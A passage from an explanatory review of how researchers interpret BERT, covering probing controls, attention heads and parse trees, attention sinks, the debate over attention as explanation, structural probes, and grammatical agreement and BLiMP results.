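Their probe received a weighted mixture of multilingual BERT's layers and learned which layers to weight most, a technique from an earlier method, edge probing. Accuracy was similar for the three systems, between 92 and 96%, but the layer weights for the verb differed. With PropBank labels, the probe relied on the layers that were also most useful for grammatical relations. With VerbNet and FrameNet labels, it gave more weight to lower layers, which contain information about the word itself. A study that used only one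 of these systems could therefore reach a different conclusion about where BERT represents semantic roles, depending on which system it used.

The systems also differ in their number of labels, which may explain part of the result. In the English data, PropBank has 5 labels and FrameNet has 189. The German data suggest that the content of the labels matters too. German PropBank has only 10 labels, but its results looked more like those for VerbNet and FrameNet. Its creators converted it from annotations based on FrameNet.

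Earlier studies had found little evidence that BERT's vectors contain information about proto-roles, which describe a participant in an event by features such as whether it is aware or acts on purpose. Kuznetsov and Gurevych also tested this, using a separate probe for each feature, and reported that some features could be recovered. They did not compare the probes' errors with a simple baseline, such as always guessing the average rating, so the strength of this result is unclear. Still, the design of the earlier probes may partly explain the negative finding.

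### Testing for structure without a probe

Another way to avoid doubts about what a probe has learned is not to train one. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, measure how much one word affects BERT's prediction of another. To find the effect of "flightless" on "penguin" in "the penguin is flightless", they first mask "penguin" and save the final vector at that position. They then mask "flightless" as well and save the new vector. The distance between the two is the effect. In general,

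f(xᵢ, xⱼ) = d(H(x without xᵢ)ᵢ, H(x without xᵢ and xⱼ)ᵢ)

where H(…)ᵢ is the vector at position i and d is the distance. Repeating this for every pair of words gives a table of effects. A standard algorithm then turns the table into a tree that links each word to a head.

On 1,000 English sentences, the method gave 41.7% of words the same head as human annotators did. A version of BERT with random weights scored 10.2%. Linking each word to the next one scored 35.0%, so BERT's advantage over a very crude rule was modest. The gap widened when the researchers ignored the direction of the links, with BERT scoring 52.1% and the rule 39.9%. Some differences between the method's trees and the annotators' were matters of convention. In "on Sunday", the method treated "on" as the head, while the annotators had chosen "Sunday", and linguists have used both analyses.

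The method has no trained parameters, but its score still depends on how it is set up. Using a different tree-building algorithm reduced the score to 33.2%, and measuring the change in the word's probability instead of the distance between vectors reduced it to 34.1%. Both scores are lower than the crude rule's. Wu and colleagues also gave the algorithm the root word of each tree, though they did the same for the baselines.

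### What a high score supports

Belinkov's 2022 review brings many of these criticisms together. He notes that researchers have treated a high score as evidence that a representation is good, or that information in it is readable or usable, often without defining these terms. He considers such absolute claims hard to support. Relative claims, such as that part of speech is easier to extract from one layer than from another, are easier to justify with good controls.

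Belinkov also repeats a point he and Glass made in 2018, that a probe may find information the model never uses. Ravichander and colleagues tested this in 2021 by training models on data in which a property was always the same, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' vectors. Only an intervention can test whether a model uses the information.

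Probing is also limited to what researchers decide to look for. They usually depend on existing labelled data, often in English, so they can miss categories that the model has learned but linguists have not labelled.

### Baselines and random controls in recent work

Probing is still common in research on newer models. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists it among six types of method for locating information inside large language models. The same doubts about controls apply, and researchers sometimes use the term "control task" to mean different things.

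*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, recommends selectivity but describes a control task only as one that assigns random labels to inputs. This omits an important part of Hewitt and Liang's design, in which a word keeps the same random tag every time it appears. If each occurrence got a new random tag, memorising the training examples would not help on the test set, so every probe would score near chance on the control, and the large MLP would look as selective as the linear probe.

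A control also has to match the shortcut a probe might take. For part-of-speech tagging, the obvious shortcut is to recognise the word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when researchers insert it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position.

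The study uses two controls to check whether position alone explains the probes' scores. One gives all states at the same position the same random label, which tests how well the probe can identify position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so only position remains useful. The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, so position cannot fully explain their success. The average gap was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

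*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a similar approach for models trained on formal tasks, such as matching nested brackets. It shuffles whole sequences of labels between examples, with ten shuffles across three training runs of each model. On the bracket task, control probes scored about 24%, the same as guessing from position, while the real probes scored 100%. This gap rules out position as the explanation for the real probes' score. The control is a weaker test of memorisation, because the shuffled labels contain no other pattern that would help on new examples.

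### Checks for a reader

Belinkov does not expect every study to use every control, and the right ones depend on the claim. These questions cover most cases:

- **What exactly did the researchers test?** The result applies to a particular trained model, layer and dataset. It may not apply to other models with the same design.
- **How well do simple alternatives do?** Static word vectors and an untrained network are more informative than the most common label. The researchers should use the same type of probe and the same amount of training data for each.
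- **Could the probe have taken a shortcut?** Look for a control that would let it succeed by the same shortcut, such as recognising words or detecting position. Random labels with no pattern are not enough.
- **Is the difference stable?** A gap of 0.2 points between two layers means little if another random starting point can reverse it.
- **If the probe failed, what else did they try?** A claim that information is missing needs tests with other probes, more data and other ways of combining the vectors. Even then, "hard to extract" is usually the safer conclusion.
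- **Would other labels give the same answer?** This matters most for claims about meaning, where linguists disagree about the categories, and for claims about which layer does what.
- **Does the claim go beyond the presence of information?** If it says that the model uses the information, a probe score is not enough, and the study needs an intervention.

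## What do BERT's attention weights show?

A probe learns its task from labelled examples, so some of its score may come from that training. Attention weights avoid this problem because BERT has already computed them. But they are harder to interpret than they look, because a token can receive a large weight and still contribute little information.

### Scoring a head against annotated grammar

Clark and colleagues treated each of the 144 attention heads in BERT-base as a classifier that needed no further training. They used Penn Treebank sentences annotated to link each word to its grammatical head, called its "parent" here to avoid confusion with attention heads. In "the penguin ate a fish", the parent of "fish" is "ate", and the relation is direct object.

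1. They ran each sentence through BERT and saved every head's attention map, a table with one row of weights per token.
2. They merged the pieces of any word that the tokenizer had split. They added up the weights going to the pieces and averaged the weights coming from them, so each word's weights still summed to 1.
3. For each word, they took the other word with the largest weight as the head's guess, ignoring CLS and SEP.
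4. They counted how often the guess matched the annotation, relation by relation. They tried both directions, because a head might link objects to verbs or verbs to objects.

English word order makes some of these links easy to guess. An adjective usually comes right before its noun, so a rule that always picks the next word finds the parent of 68.3% of adjectives. For each relation, Clark and colleagues therefore compared the best head with the best rule that always picks the word a fixed distance away.

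| Relation | Example | Best head (%) | Fixed distance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb particle | "up" in "gave up" | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| Determiner | "the" in "the penguin" | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object | "fish" in "ate a fish" | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary | "was" in "was eaten" | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Object of a preposition | "ice" in "on the ice" | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Adjective | "small" in "small penguin" | 75.6 | 68.3 |
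| Noun before a noun | "penguin" in "penguin colony" | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject | "penguin" in "the penguin ate" | 58.5 | 45.5 |

The gap between a head's accuracy and its rule's accuracy is more informative than the head's accuracy alone. The head for verb particles is nearly perfect, but a trivial rule does almost as well. The head for direct objects beats its rule by 46.8 points, which is strong evidence that its weights follow something other than distance. The head for subjects, one of the most basic relations in grammar, beats its rule by only 13 points.

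Clark and colleagues used the same method to test coreference, which is when expressions refer to the same thing, such as "the penguin" and a later "it". One head in the fifth layer put its largest weight on a correct earlier mention 65% of the time. Picking the nearest mention was right 27% of the time, picking the nearest one with the same main word 52%, and a small system of hand-written rules 69%. Coreference links tend to be longer than grammatical ones, so this result is harder to attribute to word order.

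### Why one head does not give a parse tree

With 144 heads, the best one might do well by luck. In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test on BERT-large and on a copy of the model with random weights. The best of the random copy's 384 heads found 12.9% of direct objects, compared with 86.4% for the trained model's best head and 40.5% for a fixed-distance rule. Luck therefore explains very little of the result for objects. The trained model also clearly beat the rule on subjects (60.7% against 40.4%), but only narrowly on adjectives (84.0% against 78.7%). These figures ignore the direction of each link and come from a different corpus, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, but the pattern is similar.

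Htut and colleagues then tried to extract whole parse trees by finding the maximum spanning tree, which is the tree joining all the words with the largest total weight. They gave the algorithm the correct root word. The trees were much better than those from the random copy, but only slightly better than a chain linking each word to its neighbour, which was built without a known root. Clark and colleagues found much the same for single heads. The best head found 34.5% of all parents, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word.

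One reason is that different heads track different relations. In BERT-base, the best heads for determiners and direct objects are both in the eighth layer, but they are separate heads, and a tree built from either would miss most of the other's links. Clark and colleagues therefore trained a probe to combine all 144 heads:

p(i | j) ∝ exp(Σₖ (wₖ αᵏᵢⱼ + uₖ αᵏⱼᵢ))

Here p(i | j) is the probability that word i is the parent of word j, αᵏᵢⱼ is head k's weight from word i to word j, and wₖ and uₖ are learned numbers that set how much each head counts in each direction. This probe found 61% of parents. A second version, which found 77%, also received the two words as static vectors, so it could change how much each head counted depending on the words. For "the" and "penguin", for example, it could rely on the determiner head.

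A network given only static vectors and the distance between the words scored 58%, so attention appears to add a good deal. The second probe scored 30% when given attention maps from a mostly random network. But Clark and colleagues did not run a control task, so it is unclear how much of the 77% the probe learned by itself.

Because attempts to extract trees failed, Rogers and colleagues concluded that BERT's attention weights do not seem to encode syntactic structure directly. This fairly describes single heads, but the combined probe suggests that much of the structure is spread across them. Rogers and colleagues also point out that studies of links between words often leave out the special tokens. If BERT stores part of a sentence's structure in the CLS vector, these studies would miss it.

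Fine-tuning changed little in the experiments by Htut and colleagues. The largest gain came from training BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which raised accuracy on clauses that act as subjects from 48.1 to 63.0%. But these clauses are rare, and the percentages reported for them are all consistent with a sample of 27, which would make the gain four examples.

### Recurring patterns and disabled heads

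Instead of starting from grammatical relations, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, sorted attention maps by their shape. They fine-tuned BERT-base on seven tasks from the GLUE collection, labelled about 400 maps by hand, and trained an image classifier to sort the rest. They found five patterns:

- Vertical: most tokens put their weight on the same one or two tokens, usually CLS or SEP.
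- Diagonal: each token puts its weight on the one before or after it.
- Vertical and diagonal: a mixture of the two.
- Block: when the input is a pair of texts, tokens put their weight on others in the same text.
- Heterogeneous: the map has no fixed shape and changes with the input.

Kovaleva and colleagues considered the heterogeneous pattern the most likely to contain linguistic information. Its share ranged from 32% on a paraphrase task to 61% on a task that compares pairs of questions. They called these figures upper bounds, since a map can vary with its input without following grammar. Rogers and colleagues later summarised the share as less than half of all heads, which is true of only some tasks.

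The bound is uncertain because a diagonal head could also be tracking grammar. When Kovaleva and colleagues searched for heads that link verbs to subjects, the candidates they found had diagonal attention maps. Grammatically related words are often next to each other in English, so it is hard to tell whether such a head is tracking grammar or position. The researchers suggest repeating the study in languages with freer word order.

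Kovaleva and colleagues also looked for semantic relations in the pre-trained BERT, before any fine-tuning, using 473 short sentences with FrameNet labels. In "He was becoming agitated", for example, the label links "agitated" to "He", the person who feels the emotion. Two of the 144 heads gave such links an average weight of about 0.2, above the 99th percentile for all heads. If that percentile refers to the 144 averages, one or two heads would always exceed it. The researchers call their evidence limited.

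To test whether the patterns matter, they disabled heads in the fine-tuned models by giving every token the same weight, 1/L for an input of L tokens. A disabled head still passes on an average of all the tokens but loses its learned pattern. Some heads were useful, but on every task, disabling at least one head improved the score. The largest gain from disabling a single head ranged from 0.1 points on a sentence-similarity task to 1.2 on the paraphrase task. Disabling the whole first layer raised the score on a small inference task by 3.2 points, while disabling a layer on two larger tasks lowered scores by at most 0.2.

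Some of these gains are probably luck. If disabling a head had no real effect, the best of 144 attempts would still tend to look like an improvement, and the biggest gains came on the tasks with the least data. But luck does not explain why disabling a randomly chosen head helped on average on two of those tasks. The small losses suggest that BERT has more heads than these tasks need, which fits with studies that prune heads altogether.

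Disabling either of the two FrameNet heads did not lower the fine-tuned models' accuracy on any task. Other heads may have supplied the same information, or the tasks may not have required it.

### Attention to SEP as a way of doing nothing

In 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, Clark and colleagues found that more than half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 went to SEP, the token that marks the end of a text. If attention were spread evenly over 128 tokens, two of them SEP, SEP would receive about 1.6%. Early layers put more weight on CLS, and the last layers put more on full stops and commas.

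When updating SEP, heads put more than 90% of their weight on the SEP tokens themselves. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that SEP gathers a summary of the text for other heads to use, because heads should then spread their weights over the whole text.

Clark and colleagues suggest that attention to SEP is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its usual function does not apply. The weights must sum to 1, so the head still has to put them somewhere. For example, in the head that links direct objects to their verbs, most words that are not nouns put their weight on SEP.

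The researchers also calculated gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each attention weight would affect BERT's prediction error. From the fifth layer onwards, attention to SEP is high, but the gradients for that attention are very small. This supports the idea that attention to SEP is a no-op, but it does not explain how a token can receive most of the weight and make so little difference.

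Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found the missing part of the explanation. A head multiplies each weight by a vector, so a token's contribution also depends on that vector's length. They write the head's output for token i as

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight and f(xⱼ) is token j's vector after the head's value and output matrices have transformed it. They measure the contribution of token j as the length of αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), not as αᵢⱼ alone.

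Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on SEP, whose transformed vector has a length of 0.2, and 0.1 on "penguin", whose vector has a length of 4. Multiplying weight by length gives contributions of 0.18 for SEP and 0.40 for "penguin", so "penguin" contributes more than twice as much with a ninth of the weight.

Kobayashi and colleagues found the same effect in BERT, using Clark and colleagues' Wikipedia data. SEP's contribution was generally small despite its large weights. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for SEP, so the two tended to cancel out. It was −0.34 for CLS, −0.25 for full stops and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens. Common words also tended to have shorter vectors but no smaller weights, so BERT seems to limit their influence through vector length.

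These results show that a large weight on SEP does not mean that SEP matters to the output, and they support the no-op explanation. The grammatical scores rank words by weight alone, so taking vector length into account might change which links BERT's heads appear to make. In a translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues matched words between the two languages more accurately when they took length into account.

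Vector length is still an incomplete measure, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out when the head adds them, and the rest of the layer can change the result further.

### Attention sinks in large models

Researchers have since found the same pattern in large autoregressive models, where the weight usually goes to the first token, often a special marker for the beginning of the text. Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review more than 200 studies of attention sinks and count BERT's CLS and SEP as examples. They define a sink as a token that receives a lot of attention but contains little information.

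Sinks can take up a large share of a model's attention. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80% of the attention in Meta's Llama 405B goes to the first token in a typical prompt. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues on a 15-billion-parameter model, in which the share averaged 46.7% and reached 83% in one layer.

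The no-op explanation seems to hold for at least some of these heads. Barbero and colleagues examined one in Gemma 7B, a Google model, that responds to apostrophes. The head puts its weight on the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and on the first token otherwise. The first token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest, so the head changes the representation very little unless the previous token is an apostrophe. Kobayashi and colleagues found the same kind of cancellation in BERT.

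Barbero and colleagues also propose that models learn to do this because sinks slow the mixing of information between tokens. Every attention step mixes some information, and after many layers, too much mixing can make the tokens' vectors hard to tell apart. To test the idea, they changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the effect spread through Gemma. It spread much further when they removed the marker at the beginning.

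That test is not conclusive, because removing the marker may disrupt the model in other ways. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models trained to rely on the marker can perform much worse without it, even though the heads that use it most tend to be in redundant parts of the network. A token can therefore be important to the model as a whole even if many of the heads that attend mostly to it are dispensable.

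Evidence from newer designs also fits the no-op account. Su and colleagues describe models with gated attention, in which a learned gate adjusts the attention step according to the input. If heads use sinks because they have no other way to contribute nothing, a gate should reduce the need for sinks, and these models have weaker ones.

Sinks in BERT and in autoregressive models may still have different causes. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, traced the sink on the first token to a small circuit that depends only on autoregressive models blocking attention to later tokens. BERT does not block this attention, so the circuit cannot explain its sinks.

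Peng and colleagues also say that the sink's role is still debated. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, cites a recent analysis arguing that the sink isn't empty, because it contains global information that affects the output.

### Can attention weights explain a prediction?

Researchers often highlight the words with the largest attention weights to explain why a model made a prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether this is justified, using models other than BERT. Most of these models had a recurrent network that read the text in both directions, followed by a single attention layer that combined the results.

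Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient of the output and the change in the output when they deleted the word. On film reviews, the average correlation was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with deletion, where 1 means perfect agreement. Gradients and deletion generally agreed with each other better than either did with attention. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simpler one that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65. They suspect that the recurrent network lowers the correlation because it mixes information between words before it reaches the attention layer.

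They then changed only the attention weights. Shuffling them often made little difference to the prediction. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 on the classification tasks. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the prediction was effectively the same. Such alternatives existed for many examples. An exception was patients whom the model had identified as diabetic from their medical notes, probably because a few words in the notes determined the prediction.

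Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. A trained model computes its weights from the text, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each example. A film review has 179 tokens on average and the output is a single number, so, unsurprisingly, many sets of weights give the same answer. A second explanation also does not make the first one wrong.

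Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests. First, they set all the weights equal. This barely affected performance on two news-sorting tasks, so those tasks cannot be used to judge whether attention explains anything. Second, they retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary by chance. On the diabetes task, the weights varied considerably for patients without the diagnosis, which makes the altered weights there less surprising.

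The third test was to train a whole model to make the same predictions with different weights. This was possible on all four remaining tasks, though the weights usually could not differ as much as Jain and Wallace's had. The fourth test gave various sets of weights to a simpler network that looks at each word separately. If the weights identify important words, they should help this network too. These are its F1 scores, for which 1 is perfect:

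| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to use different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights helped on all four tasks. The alternative weights were much worse on three of them, even though they came from a model with nearly the same predictions. Attention weights therefore contain information about which words matter, but other weights could also have produced the prediction.

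Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what the explanation is for. A plausible explanation gives people a sensible reason for the prediction, while a faithful one describes how the model reached it. Their results allow that attention may be a plausible explanation but give little support for treating it as the only faithful one. Its practical value to people is also in doubt, since *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) tested whether attention-based explanations help people understand a model and concluded that they cannot serve as explanations.

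The case against using attention to explain predictions is probably stronger for BERT than for the recurrent models. In those models, one attention layer fed almost directly into the output. BERT has 12 attention layers, and by the later ones each token's vector already contains information from many other tokens. A large weight on "penguin" in the tenth layer may mostly reflect information from elsewhere in the sentence.

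Clark and colleagues reply that they wanted to know what BERT had learned, not to explain its predictions. They argue that a head that links objects to verbs is evidence of learning even if the model does not always use it. This is a reasonable defence of their main finding, since the direct-object head is more accurate than guessing by distance or at random. But it does not show that BERT relies on that head to understand sentences; that would require an intervention.

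The same caution applies to large models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines what happens when a model is told not to use a particular word. In the cases where the model was most inclined to use the word, the attention weights looked almost identical whether or not it followed the instruction. The forbidden word received 1.1% of the attention when the model used it and 1.2% when it didn't, and the words "Do not" received 0.6% in both cases.

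## What does BERT know about grammar, and in which layers?

No single attention head in BERT gives a good parse tree, but probes can recover most of one from BERT's vectors. BERT also usually gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a similar ungrammatical one. It is less clear where in the network this knowledge is. Most studies find grammar easiest to extract from the middle layers, but the well-known claim that BERT's layers repeat the steps of older language software has weaker support.

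### The structural probe

A parse tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "penguins often eat fish", the other three words all depend on "eat", so each is one step from "eat" and two steps from the others. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) tested whether the distances between BERT's vectors match the number of steps between words in the tree.

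The vectors also contain information about meaning, position and much else, so their raw distances need not match. The structural probe therefore learns a matrix B that picks out the part of each vector relevant to the tree. If words i and j have vectors hᵢ and hⱼ, their squared distance is

d(i, j)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

This means subtracting one vector from the other, multiplying the result by B, and adding up the squares of the entries. Training adjusts B to bring this number as close as possible to the number of steps in the tree:

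minimise over B: Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢⱼ |steps(i, j) − d(i, j)²|

The inner sum covers every pair of words in sentence s, which has |s| words. Dividing by |s|² stops long sentences from dominating. The probe uses the same B for all sentences, so it cannot adapt to a particular tree.

Suppose, for illustration, that the vectors have four entries and the last one is high for words that name animals:

- penguins: (1, 0, 0, 3)
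- often: (0, 1, 0, 0)
- eat: (0, 0, 0, 1)
- fish: (0, 0, 1, 3)

A matrix B that keeps the first three entries and drops the last gives these results:

| Pair | Steps in the tree | Squared distance before B | Squared distance after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| penguins, eat | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| often, eat | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| eat, fish | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| penguins, often | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| penguins, fish | 2 | 2 | 2 |
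| often, fish | 2 | 11 | 2 |

In the original vectors, "penguins" is closer to "fish" than to "eat". After multiplication by B, every squared distance equals the number of steps.

Ordinary distances would not work here, because each of the three other words has to be at distance 1 from "eat" and distance 2 from the other two. Two words can be placed on opposite sides of "eat", but the third would have to be opposite both of them, which is impossible. Squared distances work because each link can have its own dimension. Two words that are two steps apart then differ by 1 in each of two dimensions, so their squared distance is 1 + 1 = 2. Hewitt and Manning give the more practical reason that squaring consistently worked better.

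To turn the distances into a tree, they connected all the words using the set of links with the smallest total distance. They also trained a second probe to predict a word's depth, the number of steps between it and the root of the tree, from the squared length of Bh. Of two linked words, the deeper one depends on the other. In the example, the same B would work for both probes, since multiplying by B gives "eat" a length of 0 and the other words a length of 1.

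### How much of the tree the probe recovers

Hewitt and Manning trained these probes on the Penn Treebank and tested them on new sentences. The table gives the share of links the probes recovered, ignoring direction, and how often they identified the root.

| Vectors | Links found (%) | Root found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None: each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's static vectors | 26.8 | 54.3 |
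| Weighted average of static vectors | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| Static vectors passed through an untrained network | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 90.1 |

The hardest baseline to beat is the untrained network, which has the same design as ELMo's first layer. ELMo's trained layer scores 17 points higher. BERT beats the baseline by more, but an untrained copy of BERT would have been a fairer comparison.

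At 82.5% accuracy, the probe would get about three of the 19 links in a 20-word sentence wrong, so Hewitt and Manning somewhat overstate their result when they conclude that the vectors implicitly contain entire syntax trees. The syntactic information is compact. BERT-base's vectors have 768 entries, but accuracy did not improve when B produced more than 64 or 128.

Other probes can recover more syntax than the structural probe. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared it with an equally small version of a conventional parser, a program that predicts parse trees. The parser found more of the links between words in seven of nine languages, although the structural probe did better on a second measure. Hewitt and Manning had expected stronger probes to score higher, but they wanted to test a stricter claim, that the distance between any two words reflects their distance in the tree.

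The match is also imperfect in a systematic way. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) applied the probe to layer 16 of BERT-large and found that the distance between linked words depended on their grammatical relation. The paper suggests that BERT represents something quantitative that ordinary parse trees leave out. Alternatively, the probe may fit some relations better than others.

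More seriously, the probe may rely partly on meaning. People often eat fish, so a probe could link "eat" and "fish" without any information about grammar. Maudslay and Cotterell tested this in 2021 with sentences that were grammatical but made no sense. The probes did worse on these sentences for every model tested, including BERT, but usually still beat the baselines. Some of the structural probe's score therefore comes from cues about meaning, but probably not all of it.

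### Agreement and distractors

Researchers can also test grammar without training a probe, by comparing the probabilities BERT assigns to different words. In "the penguins near the boat are hungry", the verb has to agree with "penguins", although "boat" is closer. "Boat" is a distractor, because a model that made the verb agree with the nearest noun would give "is" a higher probability than "are".

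Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, hid the verb and compared the probabilities that BERT gave to its singular and plural forms. He used three kinds of sentence:

- natural sentences from Wikipedia
- natural sentences with the content words replaced at random by others of the same part of speech and inflection
- hand-made sentences for particular constructions, including some with reflexive pronouns such as "themselves"

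BERT did very well on all three. The scrambled-word sentences are the most convincing, because their meaning gives no clue to the subject. In the natural version, a model might guess that "hungry" goes with "penguins" because boats do not get hungry. Goldberg's test gives BERT an advantage over the recurrent networks in earlier studies, though, since BERT can also use the words after the verb.

Bacon and Regier (2019), in *Does BERT agree?*, ran similar tests in 26 languages and on four types of agreement. BERT chose the right form 94.3% of the time overall, and over 90% of the time for each type. It did best on agreement within a noun phrase, where the words tend to be close together, and slightly worse on agreement between subjects and verbs. *Evaluating German Transformer Language Models with Syntactic Agreement Tests* (2020) points out that accuracy in Bacon and Regier's study also fell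 as the number of distractors rose. Distractors would make no difference to a model that always identified the subject correctly, so BERT probably relies to some extent on nearby words rather than on a fully reliable rule.

### Words such as "ever"

Negative polarity items are words such as "ever" and "any" that normally need a negative or similar context. "The penguin has not ever flown" is acceptable, while "the penguin has ever flown" is not. The negative word also has to be in the right place. "The penguin that did not swim has ever flown" is unacceptable because "not" belongs to the clause about swimming.

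In 2019, Warstadt and colleagues tested BERT on negative polarity items, words such as "ever" that are acceptable only in certain contexts, such as under negation. They applied five methods to the same set of artificial sentences and found that BERT had learned a good deal about the rule, but that its success varied widely between methods. Rogers and colleagues report that BERT was better at detecting the item and the word that permits it than at detecting when that word was in the wrong place. BERT seems to have learned which words go together more reliably than where the permitting word must appear.

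This variation shows that relying on a single test is risky. Anyone using only the most favourable method would have concluded that BERT knew the rule, while anyone using only the least favourable might have concluded that it didn't.

### BLiMP

BLiMP, which Warstadt and colleagues released in 2020, covers a wider range of grammar with 67 types of minimal pair. A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability than the unacceptable one, so guessing scores 50%. BERT does not produce a sentence's probability directly, so researchers usually hide one token at a time, record the probability BERT gives the original token, and add up the logarithms.

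Graichen and colleagues pooled the BLiMP scores from the 11 papers that gave results by category. These are some of the categories, with BLiMP's own examples and the median score across models:

| Category | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | Above 85% |
| Determiner–noun agreement | Rachelle had bought that chair. | Rachelle had bought that chairs. | Above 85% |
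| Pronoun agreement | Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. | Above 85% |
| Binding | Carlos said that Lori helped him. | Carlos said that Lori helped himself. | Below 75% |
| Negative polarity items | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. | Below 75% |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than six guys. | No boy knew at most six guys. | Below 75% |
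| Argument structure | Rose wasn't disturbing Mark. | Rose wasn't boasting Mark. | Below 75% |
| Island effects | Whose hat should Tonya wear? | Whose should Tonya wear hat? | Below 75% |

The best model matched or beat people in 7 of 11 categories, and all but 8 of the 368 scores were above chance. Graichen and colleagues conclude that models are better at purely formal grammar than at phenomena where grammar and meaning interact. Ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words the reader can supply, is an exception. Several models did as well as people on it, perhaps because BLiMP's ellipsis errors are easy to spot.

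Meaning may not be the whole explanation. Island effects are limits on which part of a sentence a question can be about, and many linguists attribute them to structure. They are also harder to see on the surface than the errors in the agreement examples, where one word has the wrong form and the word it has to match is often close by.

The medians describe a mixed group of models, not just BERT. Among the models with a score in every category, RoBERTa-large, a version of BERT with a different training recipe, did best, and a very small model called MiniBERT did worst. Models that did well in one category usually did well in the others, with quantifiers the main exception. Graichen and colleagues take this as evidence of general grammatical ability. Models that read in both directions also scored about 9 points higher than autoregressive ones after adjusting for the amount of training data,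 although nobody had tested a model that reads in both directions at the largest sizes.

The review's accuracy scores from other tests are harder to compare, but they partly support this pattern. Accuracy was about 11 points above average for agreement and about 9 points below average for negation and negative polarity items. But accuracy for binding and coreference, which depend on what pronouns refer to, did not clearly differ from the average.

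### Edge probing and the classical pipeline

Before neural networks, language software often worked in stages. One program tagged parts of speech, another used the tags to parse the sentence, and later ones identified names, semantic roles and coreference. Tenney and colleagues claimed that BERT's layers follow roughly the same order.

Tenney and colleagues used edge probing to turn eight different tasks into a common format. A probe receives the vectors for one or two stretches of text and predicts a label. For coreference, it might receive the vectors for "the penguin" and "it" and predict whether they refer to the same thing. The probe doesn't receive the rest of the sentence, so any information about how the two stretches are related has to come from BERT.

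They measured the location of information in two ways. The first gives the probe a weighted mixture of all the layers:

hᵢ = γ Σₗ sₗ hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾

Here hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ is the vector for token i at layer l, γ is a scaling factor, and the weights sₗ, which the probe learns, sum to 1. Their centre of gravity is the weighted average layer, Σₗ l × sₗ.

The second measure uses a series of probes. One sees only the input vectors (layer 0), the next also sees layer 1, and so on. If Δₗ is the improvement in score from adding layer l, the expected layer is

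Σₗ l × Δₗ / Σₗ Δₗ

where both sums start at layer 1. This is an invented example for a three-layer model:

| Layer | Weight | Score with layers up to this one | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 70 | |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 86 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 88 | 2 |

The centre of gravity is 0.2 + 0.6 + 1.2, or 2.0. The expected layer is (10 + 12 + 6) / 18, or about 1.6. The two numbers differ because most examples need only the early layers, but the probe gives more weight to the later ones when it can use them all.

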